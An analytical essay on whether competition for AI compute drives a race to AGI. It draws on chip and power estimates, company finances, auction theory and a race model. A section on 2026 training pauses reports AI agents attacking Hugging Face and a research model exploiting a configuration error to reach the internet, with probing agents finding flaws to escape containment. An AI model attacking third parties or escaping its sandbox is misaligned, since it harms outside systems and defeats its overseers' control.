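# Does the race for compute lead to a race for AGI, and does compute show who will get there first?

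## What is a race for compute, and how is it said to lead to AGI?

Compute is the processing capacity used to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute, and governments have begun trying to secure it for themselves and sometimes to deny it to others, as they once did with oil and steel. A compute race occurs when companies or governments add compute because their rivals are adding it.

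Several companies are also competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Many writers on AI treat the race for compute and the race for AGI as the same race, or treat the first as the opening stage of the second. On this view, whoever acquires the most chips will build the most capable AI and, eventually, AGI. The view combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. For example, someone could consistently think that nobody can compete without an enormous data centre, but that owning the largest one is only weak evidence of who will build AGI first.

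### Chips, data centres and power

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* also counts networking and storage as part of compute. This is reasonable, because GPUs that cannot pass data to one another are of little use for training a large model.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that Nvidia holds 80–95% of the AI chip market and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. This bottleneck is a large part of why companies race for compute, because one company's purchase can leave less for the others or raise the price they pay.

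People count compute in three units, which measure different things. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, so the number of FLOP is a measure of work done. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

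The H100-equivalent counts capacity, that is, how fast a stock of chips could work. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that on paper performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) a chip that performs twice as many counts as two H100-equivalents. At that speed a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to get through Grok 4's training. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month. (In practice they would need longer, since no real training run keeps its chips at their paper speed.)

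Gigawatts (GW) measure the electrical power that the chips and their servers can draw. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of them provides more computing power. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, a gigawatt can power roughly 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match about 1.2 million H100s.

The number of chips OpenAI uses can be estimated from either its power use or its spending. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and divided the power by the watts each type of chip draws. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on rental prices and OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion,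 was 1.64 million. Because the two methods share few assumptions, their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are roughly right.

OpenAI owns almost none of those chips. It rents them, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns its chips. It rents some to Anthropic, a direct competitor, uses some for advertising and other businesses, and leaves a portion to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Only DeepMind's portion is Google's allocated compute, the part of a stock that a developer uses for its leading AI models. Epoch AI concedes that it cannot measure this portion cleanly, since DeepMind's research may also serve Google's older businesses. Still, a list of the biggest owners will look quite different from a list of the biggest users, and a claim about who will build the best model should be based on the list of users.

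Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in May 2026, and that the leading developers were using less than half of it. The total is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

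Developers use their share of compute in three ways. They run experiments to find out which methods work, then do the final training run, which produces the model they release. They also run the finished model for customers or their own staff, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* used evidence disclosed with the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of the research money goes on the experiments before the final run. A well-known model's FLOP count covers only that final run, so it badly understates the compute needed to develop the model.

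### The frontier and AGI

The frontier is the highest general capability that any model has reached by a given date. No single test captures general capability, so Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scoring models on a common scale lets researchers express a lead in months. For example, on a cybersecurity version of the index, Epoch AI's researchers placed the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

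Unlike compute, AGI has no scale to measure it by. Fortune (2025) defines it vaguely, as AI that "matches or surpasses human intelligence". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, gives a definition that is easier to check, which is technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The choice of definition matters for any claim about who gets there first, since a company could meet one definition years before it met another.

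### The argument in four links

The argument from compute to AGI runs like this:

1. Actors who believe that compute decides how capable AI can be compete to get it.
2. The competition leads them to attempt AGI.
3. More compute yields more capable models.
4. So the actor with the most compute gets to AGI first.

Links 1 and 2 are about what companies and governments do. Link 3 is about machine learning and is based largely on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model.

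Link 2 does not necessarily hold, because a company can compete hard for chips to rent them out, rank advertisements, or serve a chatbot that is already good enough to sell. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into compute, models and applications, and an actor can compete at one level while ignoring the others.

The "so" in link 4 is even weaker. Developers improve their models by finding better methods as well as by adding chips. The usual measure that combines the two is effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If one developer has three times the compute of another, but the other's methods get the same result from a third of the operations, their effective compute is equal. Link 3 is still true, but we can't tell from it which developer is more likely to get there first.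 Link 4 needs the further premise that either the differences in compute are large enough to outweigh all other differences, or compute itself produces the better methods.

### The case that compute has always mattered

IAPS makes the best short case for links 1 and 3. It compares compute to oil because compute is valuable, scarce and concentrated in few hands, and governments can control it, as American export controls on chips have shown. The essay also cites the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. A flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one cost five years earlier, after inflation, even though chipmakers now produce far more computing power.

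The essay's central claim is that more efficient methods do not make compute less important. Many people had concluded the opposite in late 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and cost roughly a tenth as much to train. IAPS replies that developers who find a cheaper method use it to train larger models and serve more customers. For ten years, training runs have kept growing even as methods have become more efficient and chips have become cheaper per operation. The essay concludes that compute has been "important on every margin discovered so far", and that no company working towards AGI has ever had enough of it.

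IAPS also disagrees with John Villasenor, who wrote for the Brookings Institution that scarcity fosters innovation and that American controls had pushed Chinese companies towards very efficient training. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage overall, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips, companies would sell off their stocks of chips, and new ideas would come from universities that can afford few of them, but the opposite is happening in all three cases.

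That refutes the strong version of Villasenor's point, but it is much weaker against the version on which a developer with fewer chips stays close behind. When companies spend heavily on data centres, they show what they believe about compute, which is link 1. They may well be right, as they know their own results better than outsiders do, but their spending alone is poor evidence for link 3. The essay's better evidence for link 3 is the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores. According to the essay, this relationship has held for over a decade, though no one knows whether it will continue. If compute is "important on every margin", each holder would do better with more, but it doesn't follow that the largest holder wins.

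Compute did not always get this much attention. In an earlier article, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reduced competition in AI to data, algorithms and computing power, and complained that people in policy discussions neglected computing power as a "boring commodity".

### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the most complete early version of the full argument linking the race for compute to AGI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described companies scrambling for every power contract and electrical transformer they could find, and declared that "the AGI race has begun". He now runs a hedge fund, which Fortune put at $1.5 billion in 2025, so he has a financial interest in people believing arguments like this.

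Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, starts from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner took that as growth of 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and added another 1 to 2 for better methods. Because the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude can be added, for a total of 4.5 to 6 in four years. He compared the resulting improvement in models to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

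Extending the trend, he expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, a factor of 100,000. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which meant letting models use tools, work at a computer and think for a long time before answering. He thought the result would be something like a remote worker, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He acknowledged that the uncertainty was large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training data. Kannegieter thought the assumptions behind the date needed much more scrutiny than they had received.

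Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This definition is undemanding in one way, since it doesn't require robotics. He saw a race because such systems could do AI research, and millions of them might compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that even a lead of months could then be militarily decisive. If so, second place is worth very little, and a company or government that believes this has a strong reason to hurry.

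The same chapter extends the race to states. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, and he thought it had a clear path to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought industrial mobilisation would be a bigger obstacle than chips to building the largest computing clusters, above all supplying the 100 GW of power that a trillion-dollar cluster would need. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. His forecast for China has had a mixed reception. One commenter on *How did Leo do*, a two-year review of his predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought he had done well overall, with the possible exception of the China race, which had been central to his thesis.

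Surprisingly, much of *Situational Awareness*, the fullest early version of the argument, counts against link 4. Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better methods. He thought that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms might be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing their ideas, he also expected their methods to diverge, so that one company could get stuck for lack of data while a rival solved the problem and pulled ahead. The number of chips each company had would not have predicted which one pulled ahead. He therefore held that effective compute decides the race, and that raw compute is a large part of it. This is easier to defend than the claim that the company with the most chips wins, but harder to use for prediction, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a company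 has but can see little of its methods.

Anthropic, a company in the race, makes a plainer claim for link 4. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes the contest for global AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute", and gives two arguments. The first is that talent, data and algorithms are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". This is a claim about who can compete, and it would hold even if ten companies had enough compute. The second supplies the premise that link 4 was missing: "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. If this is true and the effect is strong, a lead in chips gradually becomes an overall lead. Anthropic makes this argument while asking for tighter controls on the chips its Chinese rivals can get, so it would be good to have confirmation from a source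 with less at stake.

### What "precursor" could mean

Someone who calls the compute race a precursor of the AGI race may mean that it causes the AGI race. A company buys chips to keep up with its competitors, which leaves it with huge capacity and a huge bill. It then develops increasingly general models to use the capacity and pay the bill. If it hadn't bought the chips, it wouldn't have tried to build AGI.

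The word "lead" may also mean only that a build-up of compute is a sign of an attempt at AGI. An inspector can infer from an order for uranium centrifuges that a country wants a bomb, even though the centrifuges are not why it wants one. On this reading, an observer who sees a very large stock of compute can infer an attempt at AGI without knowing what prompted it.

Another possibility is that both races grow out of an earlier belief that AGI is near, or at least within reach. That belief would lead people to pursue AGI and to gather the compute they think it requires. OpenAI seems to be an example. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes the company's founding announcement of December 2015, which discussed how much good or harm "human-level AI" might do, eight years before the company reported using 0.2 GW. In Aschenbrenner's account of China, the awakening also comes before the mobilisation.

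Timing is the obvious evidence of whether buying compute leads companies to pursue AGI or the reverse. If the purchases come first, there should be companies that bought compute for other purposes and only later announced that they were pursuing AGI. If belief in AGI comes first, the announcements, hiring and research programmes should predate the big purchases. Hiring and research count for more than announcements, which are easy to make and can help a company justify a data centre to its investors.

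If large compute holdings are read as a sign that a company is pursuing AGI, every large holder with no AGI programme weakens that inference. Epoch AI's finding that most of the world's AI compute sits outside the leading developers suggests that there are many such holders. Compute allocated to AGI work should be a much better sign than compute owned, but using it is partly circular, because we have to know what a company is doing with its chips before we can say how many it has allocated.

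A sudden change in the supply of compute would be better evidence, and the American export controls of October 2022 came close to being one. If ambition depends on compute, Chinese developers who lost access to the best chips should have lowered their aims, whereas if it depends on belief, they should have kept their aims and used compute more sparingly. But a developer short of chips will produce weaker models whatever its aims, so we have to look at what the developers kept trying to do, not just at their models.

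Whether compute or belief about AGI causes the race matters to anyone who wants to slow it down. Limiting chips would remove the motive for racing if compute is the cause, but if belief is the cause, limits would remove only some of the means and might strengthen the belief. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that something like this has already happened between the United States and China. American officials came to think that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, they restricted China's chips partly for that reason, and the idea of an arms race to AGI became a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If that is right, belief and compute have reinforced each other for some years, so the order of later events is weak evidence of what started the race. The early history of each company and government programme is better evidence.

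## How does competition for compute push companies to build stronger models?

A company can buy chips to keep up with its rivals and then use them to sell the model it already has. Competition for compute therefore pushes companies towards stronger models, and eventually towards AGI, only if something makes selling the old model a losing strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best companies to examine because they rent most of their compute and depend on their models for income. Anthropic also disclosed its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

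### Better models pay for more compute

The most familiar pressure is the need to pay for compute. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the compute to train the next model. A company whose model is no longer worth paying for has less money to train its next one, while its rivals have more.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Compute spending rose too. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's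 about threefold. In court testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times its 2025 bill.

However, Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of the compute that served its customers in early 2026 when its income was far smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand surged while capacity was already fixed. The loop therefore depends on forecasts, since investors and lenders pay for the next round of compute because they expect the next model to sell. Their money lets the loop move faster than revenue alone would allow, but relying on forecasts also makes it easier to break.

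In April 2026, OpenAI told investors in a memo that building compute early and aggressively had given it a critical edge. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, compared with its own 1.9 GW. Bloomberg reported on the memo, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* summarises it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented spending less as a strength. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that he complained in December that some players were "YOLO-ing".

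Soon after the memo, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon for up to 5 GW of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic more likely made the deal because it was already struggling to serve its customers than because a rival had bought compute, which would make this a compute race in the strict sense. Companies rarely negotiate a contract of that size in a week or two, and Anthropic had signed another long-term deal, with Google and Broadcom, in the same week as the memo.

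The 1.4 GW figure may also be unreliable, since it is a rival's estimate in a sales pitch. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, whereas 1.4 GW is nearly three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

Not all investors were impressed by capacity alone. Earlier in April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending, while Anthropic had shown discipline. This roughly fits the loop, in which compute attracts money when investors think a company can turn it into a model that sells.

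### Contracts signed before the revenue exists

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). About $70 billion of this is due within a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so these payments would use up about a year's revenue. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on.

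The bills grow as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will together cost about $103 billion a year on average. The yearly figures below spread each contract's total evenly over its term, except SpaceXAI's, which is based on the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Stated amount | Approximate cost per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
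|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | $161.2 billion | $32 billion | No |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches or fails to deliver |

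Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). To recoup its promised spending, the company needs annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

A company can take on obligations this far beyond its income because its suppliers help it borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. A company created for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the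 lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because they also get repaid last. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same programme, with Google guaranteeing much of the rent. The lenders have in effect turned a forecast of Anthropic's revenue into debt that somebody has to repay.

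A large compute bill pushes a company to improve its model because it probably can't multiply its revenue several times over by selling more of what it already has. The price of any given level of capability tends to fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon be competing with models that customers can download and run for little more than the cost of the chips.

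These contracts also make research cheap. Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips, so training another model on chips that customers don't need costs almost nothing extra. Weak demand would therefore not by itself remove the pressure to do research. It might increase the compute available for research, at least until the company ran short of cash.

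### Bidding for scarce chips

The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios reported that this still would not meet demand. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process and produce, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

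In a shortage, chips tend to go to whoever can earn the most from them. Suppose one company's model earns $6 for each hour a chip runs and another's earns $3. If the rent is $2 an hour, both can afford chips. If it rises to $4, the second company loses a dollar on every hour it sells and would do better to give up the chip. A better model therefore helps a company get compute, which in turn helps it build a better model.

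Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, when xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had estimated the two sites together at about 550,000 at the end of 2025, so xAI was renting a large part of its compute to a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price included a large premium. The deal has since grown into the SpaceXAI contract in the table above (xAI is now part of SpaceX).

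xAI probably rented the chips to Anthropic because Anthropic could earn more from them. xAI may still have been trying to build stronger models, since it was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and rent on this scale would help pay for that. Chips don't always go to the company that can earn the most from them. Google and Meta can use advertising profits to keep chips for their AI laboratories even when an outside customer would pay more for them.

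### A contest in which the loser pays too

Even without scarce chips or long contracts, companies may spend heavily because each wants to beat the others. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, such as a period as the only seller of the best model. Each decides in secret how much to spend on compute, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

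If one company spends $40 billion, its rival can win with $41 billion. The first would then have done better to spend $42 billion, and so on up to $100 billion, where winning is no longer worth the cost. A company that expects its rival to spend that much should spend nothing. But then the rival could win with one dollar, and the bidding would start again, so no fixed pair of bids is stable.

In the stable outcome, each company's spending is unpredictable, with every amount from zero to $100 billion equally likely. A company that spends *b* billion dollars then wins with probability *b*/100. Its expected profit is 100 × *b*/100 − *b* = 0 whatever *b* is, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. Each company spends $50 billion on average, so together they spend, on average, the full value of the prize. Neither can expect a profit, but if either dropped out, the other would get the prize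 for almost nothing.

Companies spend much less on the contest when they are unequal. If the prize is worth $100 billion to one company and only $60 billion to the other, the stronger company never needs to spend more than $60 billion. In equilibrium it spends $30 billion on average, while the weaker one stays out 40% of the time and spends $18 billion on average. Together they spend an average of $48 billion, compared with $100 billion when the companies are equal. The pressure to spend is therefore greatest between near equals, and by 2026 Anthropic had almost caught up with OpenAI in revenue.

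Unlike these bidders, a real company that loses the race keeps its chips and can rent them out, as xAI did. Losing therefore costs less, which encourages higher bids. If the loser could recover half its spending in the equal contest, each company would spend more than $50 billion two times in three, rather than half the time.

The all-pay auction also overstates the penalty for losing, because second place in AI is worth something and customers can switch to a later model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a softer contest between three developers. Each has a growing stock of compute, whose size it doesn't choose, and decides what share to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Capability research brings forward the date at which a developer reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.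 A developer's odds of winning the prize against a given rival rise by a factor of about 2.5 for each year it is ahead. But capability research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies.

Each developer in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later), *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize as a share of the total value at stake. With Gan's figures of *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 50%, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, since one of them gets the prize however fast they go.

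A larger prize raises the threshold, and the developers shift compute into research:

| Prize as a share of total value | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Share of compute put into capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 12% | 95% |

For the middle row, Gan assumed that competing developers put half their compute into research and chose *κ* to produce that result. The other two rows show what happens when only the prize changes, and 95% is the most the model allows. The direction of the effect follows from the formula, but its size depends on illustrative assumptions. One of these is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

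In Gan's model, when the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, developers put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for being ahead, because delay costs them money and adds little safety. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%. If those estimates are right, competition isn't needed to explain why companies hurry, at least in this model.

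### How far the two leaders can pull ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, from 20% to 27% after one year and 84% after five (Epoch AI rounds this to about 80%).

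In the sixth year the two leaders' share of compute would be 112%, which is impossible. Even before that, everybody else's compute would grow much more slowly, by only 28% in the fifth year after more than doubling in each of the first four. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and every other user of AI chips would have to accept the slower growth or outbid the two leaders.

Once the leaders hold most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers and builders add to the total. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Five doublings would bring it to $32 trillion, more than a quarter of current annual world output. Money is already getting tight, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projects that the largest cloud companies' investment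 will exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026.

Such growth could continue only if AI itself made the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, though their models could keep improving with better chips and methods. Slower growth would not necessarily reduce competition, because one company's extra chips are more likely to come at another's expense than when the total is growing fast enough for several companies to add compute at once.

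### Using the compute for customers instead

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in the first half of 2026, yet serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion total, about two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If competition for compute mainly led companies to sell more of their existing models, the shortage should have pushed chips towards paying customers.

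Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and received $16.3 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. It could presumably have earned more immediately by moving chips from research to serving customers. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. It paid this premium while using most of its own chips for research, so it evidently thinks the next model is worth a great deal.

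The change in shares makes Anthropic's shift away from serving customers look larger than it was, because its models also became cheaper to run and its spending on serving more than doubled. The research category also includes staff using Claude for ordinary work. These accounts cover only one company, and OpenAI, whose filing is still confidential, may divide its compute differently. Still, they are the best available evidence that extra compute goes into stronger models, and much better than a company's statements about its ambitions.

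### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August and September, which is a more direct test of the competitive pressure. OpenAI did so after discovering that its agents were behind a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

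OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed these flaws and restarted on 1 October after 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

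These pauses show that a company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI's compute costs $50 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion over 11 days, so the company gave up something of value even though the pause affected only part of that compute. But it stopped to repair particular faults and started again once it had repaired them, with the prize, the contracts and the competition for chips unchanged.

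In September, Amodei proposed more lasting measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to match it. Neither company promised to slow down alone, presumably because, as the all-pay auction suggests, a company that holds back makes it cheaper for its rival to win.

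Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down on its own. If one of the model's three developers cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls 27% as much as it would if all three were bound by the same limit. Gan also examined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. The signatories agreed to internal controls and outside audits but not to a limit on speed, so in his model the accord does not change the incentive to race.

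Spending since then suggests that the pauses delayed some training but didn't weaken the pressure to train. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $266 billion at the end of June to $314 billion in the accounts it published in November. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters. Both companies would have ordered much of this capacity long before August, so a decision to slow down might take a year or more to appear in the spending. But a company that expected to slow down would have had little reason to keep adding commitments.

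Disappointing sales could weaken the pressure to build stronger models more than a pause would. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, and that the company returned to an operating loss. The $567 million loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations, so it is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic says a shortage of compute was holding it back, which would give it more reason to buy compute. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is instead nearing saturation. If so, an early sign may be Anthropic cancelling its contract with SpaceXAI, the only one of its five largest that it can leave simply by giving notice.

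## Are the companies and states that gather compute trying to build AGI?

Anthropic puts most of its compute into building stronger models, but most AI chips belong to organisations that also do other things. Outsiders can often find out only roughly how many chips an organisation has. That number is weaker evidence that the organisation is trying to build AGI than it seems, especially for states.

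### Where the world's AI compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The table gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The figures for Google and Meta include chips that may not have been running yet.

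| Developer | Compute of the whole company, in H100-equivalents | Share that goes to its leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nearly all |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Nearly all |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Nearly all |
| Google | 5 million | Slightly under half |
| Meta | 2.3 million | About half |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the compute that was running. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories used perhaps another 15%, and cloud companies used up to 5% to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. These shares add up to between 35% and 50%, which is how Epoch AI arrives at its figure of less than half. It warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data.

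Epoch AI names some likely users of the remainder but doesn't try to divide it among them. They include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and people who use AI for video, biology or robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, also use a great deal of compute.

Some of the remaining compute may still go into attempts at AGI. It includes DeepSeek's chips, for example, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own laboratories. The five leading developers also spend some of their share on serving customers. So "less than half" is an estimate of how much compute the best-supplied developers use, and the share that goes into attempts at AGI could be quite different.

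Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, almost three times what OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI because it shares Google's compute with other users. Google Cloud takes about half of the total, partly for outside customers and partly to run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with recommender systems and other internal uses. Epoch AI guesses that those internal uses take more compute than Gemini does within Google Cloud. If so, DeepMind had slightly less than half of Google's total, or a little under 2 million of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running.

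Meta also owned more compute than OpenAI rented. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta used about half of it for frontier AI and half for recommender systems. Its recommender systems are large transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, so both can run on much the same hardware. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to prioritize frontier AI. He offered top researchers enormous pay and promised Meta's new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta signed large cloud contracts to help keep that promise, but it could also move chips it already owned from recommender systems to frontier AI. A count of Meta's own chips might not have shown that change.

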